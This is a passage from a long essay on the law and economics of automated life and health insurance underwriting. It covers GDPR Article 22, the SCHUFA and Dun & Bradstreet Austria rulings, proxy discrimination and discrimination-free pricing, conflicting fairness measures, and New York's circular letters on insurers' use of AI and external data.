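The model act also doesn't define how specific a reason must be. Federal lending rules do, and they bar a lender from simply telling a rejected borrower that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Without a similar provision, a life insurer could argue that "your mortality score was too high" is the specific reason. The argument seems weak, since the applicant is also entitled to the information behind the reason, and she can't check a score given without that information. Some newer state rules, such as Colorado's notice duties of 2026, address automated decisions directly.

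The model act also bars an insurer from refusing someone merely because another insurer did, or because of information from an organisation, such as MIB, that gets its data mainly from insurers. The insurer must investigate and rely on what it finds. An insurer that used a model to refuse people on the basis of MIB codes alone would break this rule, however accurate the model was.

### Europe's rule against decisions by software alone

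European lawmakers worried more about computers making decisions about people, with no human to challenge, than about errors in files. In 1978 France restricted decisions based solely on an automated profile, and in 1995 an EU directive extended a similar rule to every member state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For an insurance application, the controller is normally the insurer.

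Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require the insurer to give an applicant certain information without being asked. Article 13 covers data the insurer collects from her. Article 14 covers data it gets elsewhere, and normally allows it up to a month to inform her. Article 15 lets her request a copy of her data and much of the same information later. If the insurer makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles also require it to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for her.

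Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A refusal of life cover would normally qualify too, especially if the applicant needs the cover to get a mortgage. It is less clear whether a slightly higher premium would qualify.

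The insurer can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or she explicitly consents. When the insurer relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must itself contain suitable safeguards.

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, insurers cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, which an underwriter who confirms 300 computer refusals in an hour is not doing.

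If a person really reviews the decision, Article 22 no longer applies. The insurer then doesn't have to offer a second human review, which is reasonable, but it also no longer has a clear duty to explain the logic. The GDPR therefore gives the fullest right to an explanation to applicants refused by software. An applicant refused by a human underwriter can still get a copy of her data, but she may not get the reason. The American state laws give both applicants the same right to reasons.

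### Which exception a life insurer can use

Health data make automated life underwriting harder to justify than automated lending. Article 22(4) restricts the use of special categories of data, which include health, genetic data, race and religion. Even a decision that fits one of the three exceptions can be based on such data only if the applicant explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects her rights allows it. A life insurer that asks about health therefore can't rely on contractual necessity alone.

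An insurer can't easily avoid the rule on sensitive data by replacing health questions with other data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2022 that data count as sensitive if they reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In 2024 it treated customers' online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even for medicines sold without a prescription. By that standard, a prescription history is clearly health data, and a score used to infer illness from someone's shopping probably is too.

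An insurer that sells online can seek explicit consent by asking the applicant, before she submits the form, to agree that software will decide using her health answers. But consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if her only alternative is to go without insurance. Her consent is more likely to be valid if she can choose a human underwriter at no extra cost. She can also withdraw it at any time before the decision, so the insurer needs to have a human underwriter available anyway.

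Contractual necessity is also open to challenge, because the 2018 guidelines treat automation as unnecessary if a less intrusive method would work, and underwriters worked without software for two centuries. An insurer could reply that it can't offer instant cover or very cheap small policies if a person has to read every form. No court has settled whether automation is necessary for life insurance.

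National law gives insurers only a limited basis for automated underwriting. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows automated decisions, including decisions based on health data, when an insurer provides benefits under an insurance contract. The insurer must either grant the request or apply binding fee scales for medical treatment, and if it applies the fee scales and doesn't pay in full, it must offer human review. The drafters were thinking mainly of claims, such as a dental bill that a private health insurer pays automatically. On a natural reading, the section does not cover a refusal to issue a policy. Ireland lets insurers process health data when this is necessary and proportionate for a policy, but an automated refusal still needs a separate exception under Article 22.

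These rules push European life insurers towards a common arrangement in which software accepts the easy cases and sends everyone else to an underwriter. An applicant who is automatically accepted at the advertised price gets what she asked for, so she has little reason to complain. Gen Re describes much the same process, adopted for commercial reasons.

### SCHUFA: a score can be the decision

Often one company calculates a score and another refuses the customer. The CJEU considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors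 and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in legal protection, because if the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court asked the CJEU whether the score itself was an automated decision.

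The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 where the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court broke the article into three conditions. First, there has to be a decision, a term the court read broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision has to rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score. Third, the decision has to affect the person significantly. On this condition, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

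The court then found support for this reading in the article's purpose. If a score were only a preparatory step, companies could escape the rules by dividing the work between them, and nobody would owe the customer an explanation. The court also settled an older dispute by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company breaches it by making an unauthorised automated decision even if the person affected does not object.

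The judgment also limits what national governments can authorise. A law that permits automated decisions must provide for human intervention and a way to contest the result, and must require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. It cannot decide in advance how to balance a company's interests against an individual's. The German government therefore could not solve the problem for life insurers merely by declaring automated refusals lawful.

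The ruling's reach depends on facts that differ between industries. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the CJEU took its description of lenders' behaviour from the Wiesbaden court. The CJEU gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

In the next case, an operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming that trade secrecy protected everything it hadn't already told her. In 2019 the court ruled against the agency, which had said little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

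The order was final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, declined because it considered that the agency had already told CK enough. She sued again, and the second court appointed an expert. He concluded that she needed the data used, the formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the result, he also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

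The court had reason to want a check, because the information the agency had given CK suggested that her credit was very good, yet the operator had received an assessment that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must help them understand the decision so that they can use their right to contest it, and must show which of their data the software used. The court held that neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't refuse an explanation on the grounds that its model is too complex.

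The court suggested that, for a score like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The court also held that the agency would have to explain the gap between the favourable score it had shown her and the unfavourable one behind the refusal, if the Austrian court confirmed the gap.

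The CJEU held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

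### A vendor's mortality score under the two rulings

Suppose a vendor uses prescriptions, driving records and credit data to calculate a mortality score from 0 to 100, where higher is healthier. An insurer automatically refuses anyone who scores below 30. The refusal is an automated decision, and under SCHUFA the vendor's calculation probably is too. Each company needs an exception under Article 22, and because the score uses prescriptions, each also needs the applicant's explicit consent or a suitable law. A consent form that mentions only the insurer may not cover the vendor.

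An insurer might instead send every applicant who scores below 30 to an underwriter. If the underwriter orders a medical examination and accepts 60% of them, the score has affected little except the waiting time. If she refuses 97%, the vendor is in nearly the same position as SCHUFA, even though a human signs each refusal. The CJEU asked whether the agency's software produced the score automatically and how strongly the lender relied on it, so having a person at the insurer make the final decision doesn't necessarily take the vendor outside Article 22. An insurer can assess its position by counting how often its underwriters depart from the score.

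A vendor that only runs the insurer's model on the insurer's instructions is a processor under the GDPR, and the insurer alone answers for the decision. Reinsurers often supply underwriting software to insurers and may also be processors, but a reinsurer that sets the scoring method and uses applicants' data to improve its own products looks more like a controller.

After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a lawful explanation could be short. An applicant might learn that her score was 24, that the insurer accepts scores of 30 or more, and that two prescriptions for opioid painkillers lowered her score most. She might also learn that she would have scored 41 without them and that her credit history made no difference to the outcome. A vendor can produce these figures even for a machine-learned model by changing one input at a time and rerunning the model.

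But a counterfactual leaves the company some choice about what to reveal. Removing the prescriptions might raise her score to 41, and moving her to a richer postcode might raise it to 33. Either change would have got her accepted. A company that mentioned only the prescriptions would be telling the truth but omitting the more troubling fact. The judgment doesn't specify which counterfactuals a company has to report, though its requirement to explain the principles actually applied gives an applicant grounds to object to a selective answer.

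An American applicant with the same score would learn less from the vendor. If the vendor is a consumer reporting agency, she can see the data in her file, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require the agency to give her "risk scores or predictors". State reason-giving laws, where they exist, may help her more because they bind the insurer, but the insurer must first get the reason from the vendor. A contract entitling the insurer to reasons for each applicant would solve this more simply than a lawsuit.

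None of the leading rulings on Article 22 concerns an insurer. The closest decisions by regulators involve German lenders. In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to tell a customer why its software had rejected his credit card application despite his high income and good credit record. Hamburg's authority fined another financial company about €492,000 in 2025 for similar refusals to explain. An insurer that answered a request for reasons with general remarks about its scoring method would have trouble arguing that its case was different.

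### Changes in Britain and proposals in Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, and its provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. For most data, a company no longer needs one of the three exceptions and can rely on almost any lawful ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make their case, get human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

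Life insurers gain little from this, because the Act keeps the stricter rule for health data. An automated decision based on such data is allowed only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Since 2018, British law has recognised that certain insurance purposes can meet the public interest test. An insurer that can show necessity may therefore refuse people automatically without their consent, but it could have made much the same argument before the change.

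The Act leaves "meaningful" to be worked out in practice. In June 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, promised updated guidance on automated decisions and a statutory code of practice on AI. Because the two CJEU rulings came after Brexit, British courts may take account of them but don't have to follow them.

The EU may loosen Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision, which would settle the argument about necessity. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In a separate paper, it argues that the new necessity test would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

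The member states seem to have shared some of these doubts. Their first draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), appeared to drop the new structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament should settle its position in February, after which the two sides will negotiate. Until they agree, the present Article 22 applies. Even the Commission's version would leave the restriction on health data in place, so a life insurer would still need consent or a specific law. The AI Act's separate right to an explanation does not depend on these negotiations.

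### Whether reasons do any good

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, two scholars of technology law, argued in 2017 that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need, because it leaves the individual to ask for the explanation, understand it and then challenge the decision. CK's case supports their argument. She won a final order in 2019 but received nothing more from the agency, and more than five years later she was still in court over a €10 phone contract. The explanation she did have pointed to the opposite result from the one she got.

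A true explanation can also be useless to the applicant. If she was denied the preferred class because of her mother's early heart attack, she can do nothing about it. If the reason is something she reported herself, such as drinking 25 units a week, she may simply report 10 to the next insurer. Precise counterfactuals make such lying easier because she can learn from them how much to understate her drinking.

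The objection about unfairness is more serious. Nobody can tell from one applicant's letter whether a postcode or a credit record is acting as a proxy, and an accurate explanation may even make a discriminatory refusal look legitimate.

The best argument for giving reasons is that files contain mistakes. In a 2012 FTC study, 1,001 Americans checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in five got an error corrected, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough to raise the price of a loan or insurance. Medical and prescription files may be more or less accurate than credit reports, but often only the person concerned can recognise that an entry belongs to someone else. If she is given the reason for a decision, she knows which entry to check.

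Reasons can also help someone whose file is correct. Insurers disagree about many conditions, and some apply older standards to diabetes than others. If an applicant knows that diabetes was the reason for the decision, she can ask her doctor for recent test results and apply to a more lenient insurer. Gaming is less of a problem here than it seems, because a laboratory result is harder to distort than an answer about drinking.

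A duty to give reasons also affects the insurer before anyone applies. The insurer can't lawfully buy a score that nobody can explain, and it has to keep a record of what each decision relied on. The duty has this effect only if the reasons given are the real ones. A company can produce a plausible letter without knowing why its model refused someone, and a language model makes such letters very easy to write.

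The critics are right that giving each applicant reasons does little to expose discrimination. A regulator that collected thousands of refusal letters could notice that one postcode or one kind of debt kept appearing, but it would also need to know which groups the applicants belonged to and how similar people in other groups had fared. The letters don't contain that information, and many insurers don't collect it.

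## Predictive models and discrimination by proxy, from the mid-2010s

The bans on pricing by race and sex date from a time when underwriters used a short list of risk factors, and an insurer could comply by removing one. In the 2010s the lists became very long, and a file with hundreds of variables often contains enough information to reconstruct the one the insurer removed. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) cites a 2015 survey of American property and casualty insurers in which 42% of executives said they already used big data in pricing, underwriting or choosing risks, and 77% expected to within two years. Life insurers were adopting accelerated underwriting in the same period.

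### How a model can price by race without recording it

An insurer builds a predictive model by finding the weights that best reproduce past claims. Suppose women have claimed more than men, but the data don't record sex. Any variable that differs between women and men, such as occupation or choice of shops, will then help to predict claims. The fitting procedure will give it weight for that reason, even if nobody intends or notices this.

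Prince and Schwarcz, two American law professors, define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful to the company at least partly because of its link with that group. Companies can do this deliberately, as in redlining, when financial firms refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, but a predictive model can also do it without anyone intending it.

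Their example is a life insurer whose model charges members of a certain Facebook group more. The group campaigns for Black Americans to have better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which strongly predict some cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have family with these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims, so the insurer is discriminating by genetic risk. It is probably not using membership as a proxy for race, even if Black applicants pay more as a result, because membership would predict claims just as well in a model that controlled for race. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for American legislators, outlines a case where Facebook "likes" do act as a proxy for race, predicting mortality because they correlate with it.

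These examples suggest a test in which an analyst adds the protected characteristic to the model and checks whether the suspect variable's effect changes. The variable was only a proxy if its effect disappears, and partly one if its effect shrinks. The Federal Trade Commission applied this test to credit scores in car insurance in 2007. The scores still predicted claims after race was added to the model, and they acted as a proxy for race only to a small degree. Black drivers still had lower scores on average and paid more because of them.

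Prince and Schwarcz argue that deleting proxies such as postcode as well achieves little, because the refitted model gives more weight to other variables that carry the same information, and these new proxies are harder for a person to recognise. They consider this substitution nearly inevitable when the protected characteristic contains information about claims that the permitted data do not capture more directly. Better permitted data can therefore reduce the problem. If Black Americans die younger because of low incomes and poor access to health care, a model that includes data on both gains less from a proxy for race.

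Deleting proxies also discards useful information. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts native language with diabetes. Where language closely follows race, it has little direct effect on claims and acts mainly as a proxy. Diabetes is also more common in some ethnic groups, but it raises the health costs of anyone who has it. A health insurer that deleted diabetes from its model would lose an important predictor.

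Prince and Schwarcz prefer other remedies. A law could list the factors that insurers may use, as the Affordable Care Act does, or require a plausible causal link between each factor and claims. It could also require models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. Actuaries have since worked out the mathematics of such models in detail.

### Three prices for the same job

Lindholm and colleagues write Y for the cost of a customer's claims, X for her permitted characteristics and D for her protected ones. E[Y | X] means the average cost among people with characteristics X. They define three prices:

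- best estimate: E[Y | X, D]
- unaware: E[Y | X]
- discrimination-free: the sum, over every group d, of E[Y | X, d] × P\*(d)

P\*(d) is the weight for group d. The weights must add up to 1 and be the same for every customer, whatever her value of X.

A hypothetical insurer has 1,000 customers, half manual workers and half office workers. Group B, which the law protects, makes up 80% of the manual workers and 20% of the office workers. Manual workers cost the insurer 120 each in group A and 200 in group B. Office workers cost 100 in group A and 180 in group B. So manual work adds 20 to the cost in either group, and membership of group B adds 80 in either occupation.

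The best-estimate price charges each person her expected cost. It is the most accurate of the three and plainly unlawful, since it uses group membership directly. An insurer that deletes the column for group gets the unaware prices, which are simply the average cost in each occupation:

manual: 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 200 = 184

office: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 180 = 116

The gap between the occupations is now 68, although the work itself accounts for only 20. The other 48 comes from the surcharge for group B, which the insurer still collects through occupation.

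For the discrimination-free price, the insurer keeps the four expected costs but averages them with the same weights in both occupations. Since half of all its customers belong to group B, the natural weights are equal:

manual: 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 200 = 160

office: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 180 = 140

The gap falls to 20. All three methods collect an average of 150, so the insurer's total income doesn't change.

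| Customers | Number | Expected cost | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, group A | 100 | 120 | 184 | 160 |
| Manual, group B | 400 | 200 | 184 | 160 |
| Office, group A | 400 | 100 | 116 | 140 |
| Office, group B | 100 | 180 | 116 | 140 |
| Average, group A | 500 | 104 | 129.60 | 144 |
| Average, group B | 500 | 196 | 170.40 | 156 |

In both groups, the correction lowers prices for manual workers and raises them for office workers. Group B pays less on average, but a fifth of its members pay 24 more than before. The largest error in the unaware prices affects group A's manual workers, a minority of that group, who cost 120 to insure but pay 184 because most manual workers belong to group B.

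Comparison with a second insurer shows why this counts as discrimination and not just averaging. Suppose the second insurer's customers have the same four expected costs, but group B makes up half of each occupation. If it ignores group membership, it charges manual workers 160 and the others 140. A manual worker then pays 184 at one company and 160 at the other, only because the mix of groups among manual workers differs between the two. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) defines a pricing method as avoiding proxy discrimination if it produces the same prices for any two sets of customers that differ only in how the permitted and protected characteristics are associated.

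Ignoring D therefore leads to proxy discrimination only when the permitted characteristics carry information about group membership and membership still affects expected cost once those characteristics are known. If group B cost no more than group A within each occupation, the three prices would be identical.

Unlike Prince and Schwarcz's definition, this one doesn't require harm to a disadvantaged group. The 2022 paper illustrates the method with invented health claims in which women claim more than men and make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers. Ignoring sex produces a surcharge of about 30% for smoking, and the correction cuts it to about 9%. If women had smoked less than men, ignoring sex would have hidden part of the cost of smoking, and the correction would have raised the surcharge. The formula takes no account of past injustice, and the paper notes that it works identically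 if the labels "woman" and "man" are swapped.

### When the total comes out wrong

In the worked example, average prices match average claims because being in group B adds the same 80 in both occupations. If manual workers in group B instead cost 240, claims average 166, but equal weights give prices of 180 and 140, which average 160, so the insurer loses 6 per customer. The loss arises because the extra cost of group B is highest in the occupation where most of group B works, and weights that are the same in every occupation do not account for this.

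Lindholm and colleagues offer several repairs, and the choice between them is partly a matter of preference. The insurer can add 6 to every price, raise every price by 3.75%, or change the weights. If it gives group B a weight of 56%, the prices become 187.20 and 144.80, which average 166. None of these repairs involves inferring a customer's group from her occupation, but the size of the correction depends on how occupation and group are associated among the insurer's customers.

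### Why the method needs protected data

An insurer can't calculate 160 and 140 from occupations and claims alone. Its records would show average costs of 184 and 116, but they would show the same averages if group membership made no difference and manual work itself cost 68 more. The correct prices would then be 184 and 116. To tell these situations apart, someone has to know which group each past customer belonged to.

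The insurer does not need this information about a new applicant, because her quote depends only on her occupation. This makes the demand for data less intrusive than it sounds. Many insurers have never recorded race, however, so American regulators have turned to estimating it from names and addresses. European insurers need legal permission to process data on race.

*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes a neural network that can calculate these prices when only some records include the protected characteristic. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) deals with data altered to protect customers' privacy. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative to the formula for discrimination-free prices and a way to handle several protected characteristics at once.

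More data doesn't always help. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of an insurer that uses education as a risk factor and has a category for graduates of girls' colleges. There are no men in that category, so the insurer can't estimate what a man in it would cost. It has to drop the variable, merge categories or assume, without being able to check, that sex has the same effect in every education category.

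### Fairness measures that conflict

With discrimination-free prices, group B in the example of 1,000 customers still pays 156 on average and group A pays 144, because a larger share of group B does manual work. Many people would call that unfair. Others would object that each person should pay for their own risk, or that access to insurance matters most.

If everyone pays their expected cost, people with equal risks pay equal prices, and the groups pay 104 and 196 on average. To equalise the averages using occupation alone, the insurer must charge everyone 150, so a person who costs 100 pays as much as one who costs 200. By also pricing on group, the insurer could keep the gap of 20 between occupations and still charge both groups 150 on average, with prices of 166 and 146 for group A and 154 and 134 for group B. But two manual workers would then pay different prices because of their group,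 which is direct discrimination.

Approval rates can differ between groups even when prices do not. Suppose the insurer refuses all manual workers and charges office workers 116. Its customers in both groups pay the same price, but it has accepted 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A regulator that looked only at the prices of policies sold would miss this difference. To accept 80% of group B as well, the insurer would have to accept 300 of that group's manual workers while refusing all of group A's 100 manual workers.

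Statisticians use stricter versions of these ideas. Demographic parity requires the distribution of prices, not just the average, to be the same for every group. Equalised odds requires this only among people who turn out to have the same claims. Predictive parity requires the distribution of claims to be the same for every group among people who pay the same price.

*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case in which a price that seems clearly right fails all three fairness tests. One permitted characteristic determines the average claim, and another determines how widely claims vary around that average. Group membership is correlated with both characteristics but adds no further information about claims. The obvious price follows the first characteristic, which could not reasonably be called a proxy. This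 price fails demographic parity because the groups differ in that characteristic. It fails predictive parity because the spread of claims differs by group even among people who pay the same price.

Their 2024 paper shows that passing a test also proves little, because a price can satisfy demographic parity and still discriminate by proxy. The paper includes an example of a price that passes all three tests while using the protected characteristic directly. An insurer therefore needs separate evidence to show that its average prices are equal and that it avoids proxies.

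Methods that force prices to satisfy demographic parity can produce results that are hard to explain to a customer. In one of the 2024 paper's invented health examples, women aged 30 have high costs because of pregnancy, and women aged 50 have equally high costs because of age. A method that adjusts the final prices gives both groups the same discount, though only the younger women's costs come from being female. This method predicted claims better than the discrimination-free price did, but it did so by using the customer's sex.

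The conflict between pricing by risk and avoiding discrimination is partly a matter of degree. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich, 2026) measures it. When an insurer merges price classes, the mix of protected groups becomes more similar from class to class, but prices move away from individual risk. The paper proves that beyond a certain degree of similarity, no set of classes can charge every customer a price that exactly matches their risk. It also proves that two ways of dividing customers can have the same similarity score yet require very different distortions of individual prices to achieve the same result for the protected groups. A regulator that set a limit on this score alone would therefore not know how much the limit distorted individual prices.

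### Actuaries' objections and the replies

Predicting claims is too weak a test of a legitimate risk factor when some of the prediction comes from a characteristic the law bars insurers from using. Many actuaries hold that any variable that predicts claims is legitimate, whatever else it correlates with, and this is right for much of what insurers use. In the worked example, however, occupation predicts a difference of 68, of which 48 is a surcharge for belonging to group B. The insurer therefore recovers 60% of the surcharge of 80 that the law forbids.

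The 2024 draft of the NAIC's *Regulatory Guidance and Considerations* on accelerated underwriting shows how hard it is to write this distinction into a rule. It suggests that regulators look for a rational explanation of why a variable correlates with expected losses. Manual work would easily pass, since it is easy to think of reasons why it might damage health. The draft also suggests asking insurers how they make sure that the correlation of external consumer data with risk "is not outweighed by any correlation to a protected class(es)". The two correlations can't be weighed against each other, because much of occupation's correlation with cost comes from its correlation with group B. A better test would be to add the group to the model and measure how much of occupation's correlation with cost remains.

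Adverse selection is a more practical worry. An insurer that charges office workers 140 when they cost 116 on average will lose them to a rival that charges 125, and will be left with the manual workers, who pay 160 and cost 184. No company can keep discrimination-free prices for long on its own, so the rule has to bind the whole market. Even then, some office workers may go without cover. How many is an empirical question, but the modest effects of Germany's switch to unisex health premiums suggest that a correction of this size need not be ruinous.

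Actuaries object most strongly to demographic parity, the requirement that average prices be equal across groups. Lindholm and colleagues point out that each insurer has a different mix of customers. If age correlates with race among one company's customers but not another's, demographic parity could stop only the first from using age. Such a restriction based on sex would also conflict with the European Commission's guidelines on correlated risk factors. The 2024 paper concludes that demographic parity is "not a reasonable requirement for insurance portfolios".

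But the same authors add a caution that seems to me to matter more than the objection, 

because it exposes a limit of their own definition. Data from wearable devices or driving monitors can be so detailed that race adds nothing to the prediction. Proxy discrimination then disappears by definition, yet the data may record habits, such as driving at night, that follow from a history of restricted jobs and housing. Black customers could still pay more, and no proxy test would detect a problem. The authors therefore recommend monitoring differences between groups and looking for their sources, even where the law doesn't require equality.

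### Measured disparities in life and health insurance

Much of the research described so far uses invented customers. The main health example in the 2022 paper is synthetic, and Hansen and colleagues illustrate their results with car insurance. There is less evidence from the actual underwriting of life and health insurance, partly because insurers rarely release their data.

*Algorithmic Bias Under the EU AI Act* (Mahajan, Agarwal and Gupta, 2025) reports that customers in the lowest income fifth paid 5.8% more than a fair benchmark for life insurance and 7.2% more for health insurance. On a fair premium of €1,000, that is an extra €58 or €72. The paper describes its data as 12.4 million real monthly policy records from four European insurers, covering quotes, sales and claims from 2019 to 2024. It simulates the effects on insurers' capital and the fines they might face.

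The study compared a generalized linear model (GLM) with a machine-learning model built from decision trees. Neither model used sex, disability, a proxy for ethnicity or the deprivation of the customer's postcode. The researchers kept those variables to check the results. No human reviewed quotes between 10 pm and 6 am, which let the researchers separate the software's prices from changes made by underwriters.

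The machine-learned model ranked risks more accurately than the generalised linear model, but its largest gap between groups on an equalised-odds measure was 0.208, against 0.069. Much of the difference came from a few proxies. An occupation code for people outside the workforce added €42 to women's premiums, and a combination of urban density and deprivation added €31 in low-income postcodes. Retraining the machine-learned model cut its equalised-odds gap to 0.091 with almost no loss of accuracy. The retraining applied a penalty whenever a second model could predict the protected characteristics from the first model's internal data.

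The 5.8% and 7.2% figures are best treated as provisional. The abstract calls the results "preliminary" and ties them to stress scenarios, while the discussion presents them as what ordinary machine-learned pricing does. The conclusion cites a 15-year back-test, though the data cover only six years. The paper measures deprivation with an index that exists only for England but credits it to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Outsiders need approval from McKinsey and Moody's to see even an extract of the data, so the findings are hard to check. The overcharge, if real, would not by itself be unlawful in most places, because low income is rarely a protected characteristic.

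A better-documented disparity comes from health care rather than underwriting. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues used one large hospital's records to examine software that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The software scored patients by predicted spending, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

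The designers of that software could fix it by predicting illness instead of spending. A health insurer that underwrites individuals cannot do the same, because it has to cover the spending itself. In underwriting, the same pattern would work in favour of a group that receives less care than it needs, because the group would look cheap to insure.

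## New York and Colorado: testing outcomes, from 2019

The New York State Department of Financial Services regulates insurers in the second-largest life insurance market in the United States. Faegre Baker Daniels' *New York Takes the Lead on Insurers' Use of Big Data* reports that the department began investigating underwriting by life insurers in the state in 2017. The department found insurers using credit records, home ownership, education, professional licences, court records, and figures on smoking, addiction and mortality in the applicant's area. *An Unconventional Circular Letter* (2019), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the department also found models that purportedly predicted health from people's purchases, social media and phone use, and appearance in photographs.

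### New York's 2019 letter

The department responded in January 2019 with Insurance Circular Letter No. 1. Under the letter, before using external consumer data, life insurers had to check for themselves that the source did not collect or use prohibited criteria such as race, and a vendor's assurance was not enough. They also had to show that using the data was not unfairly discriminatory, with support from actuarial principles or experience and a valid explanation of why the data separate people with higher mortality from those with lower mortality.

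In the letter, the department expected insurers to explain why their data predict risk, in addition to providing actuarial justification. A score based on grocery purchases, for example, might predict deaths well without anyone at the insurer knowing why. The department considered an explanation particularly important when nobody could show a causal link and the data put a protected group at a disadvantage. But the letter included no method for measuring that disadvantage.

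New York's department was more specific about the reasons insurers had to give. An insurer that used external data had to give an applicant the details of all the information behind an adverse decision, including its source, and could not withhold them by citing a vendor's trade secrets. The department counted both a "rate differential" and the loss of access to accelerated underwriting as adverse decisions. So an insurer must give a New Yorker a reason if it takes her out of accelerated underwriting and requires a blood test because of a score based on her purchase history. Under the NAIC's 1981 model act, it would have to give a reason only if it went on to refuse her coverage or charge her more than the standard rate.

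In a circular letter, the department tells insurers how it reads existing statutes and what it is likely to enforce. The letter doesn't change the law, but *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, notes that courts have given the department's readings some deference.

### What the 2024 letter added

Circular Letter No. 7, of July 2024, covers insurers of every kind, including health maintenance organisations. Its definition of external data excludes MIB reports, driving records, prescription data and criminal history searches. But the letter also covers any AI system used in underwriting or pricing, whatever data the system uses, so it applies to a machine-learned score built only on prescription data.

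The new letter sets out a test, which the insurer runs before it starts using a system, at least once a year afterwards, and after any material change:

1. Check whether the system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group or on similarly situated customers. If it doesn't, stop.
2. If it does, look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. If there is none, change the system and start again.
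3. If there is one, search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would still meet the business need. If one exists, adopt it and test again. If none exists, repeat the search every year.

The department names several measures an insurer might use but sets no pass mark. The choice of measure can make the same disparity look modest or severe. If an insurer accepts 90% of white applicants and 72% of Black applicants, the adverse impact ratio, which divides the lower acceptance rate by the higher, is 0.8, while the odds ratio for refusals is 3.5. The insurer decides what threshold to apply to each measure, and it must document its reasoning and show it to the department on request.

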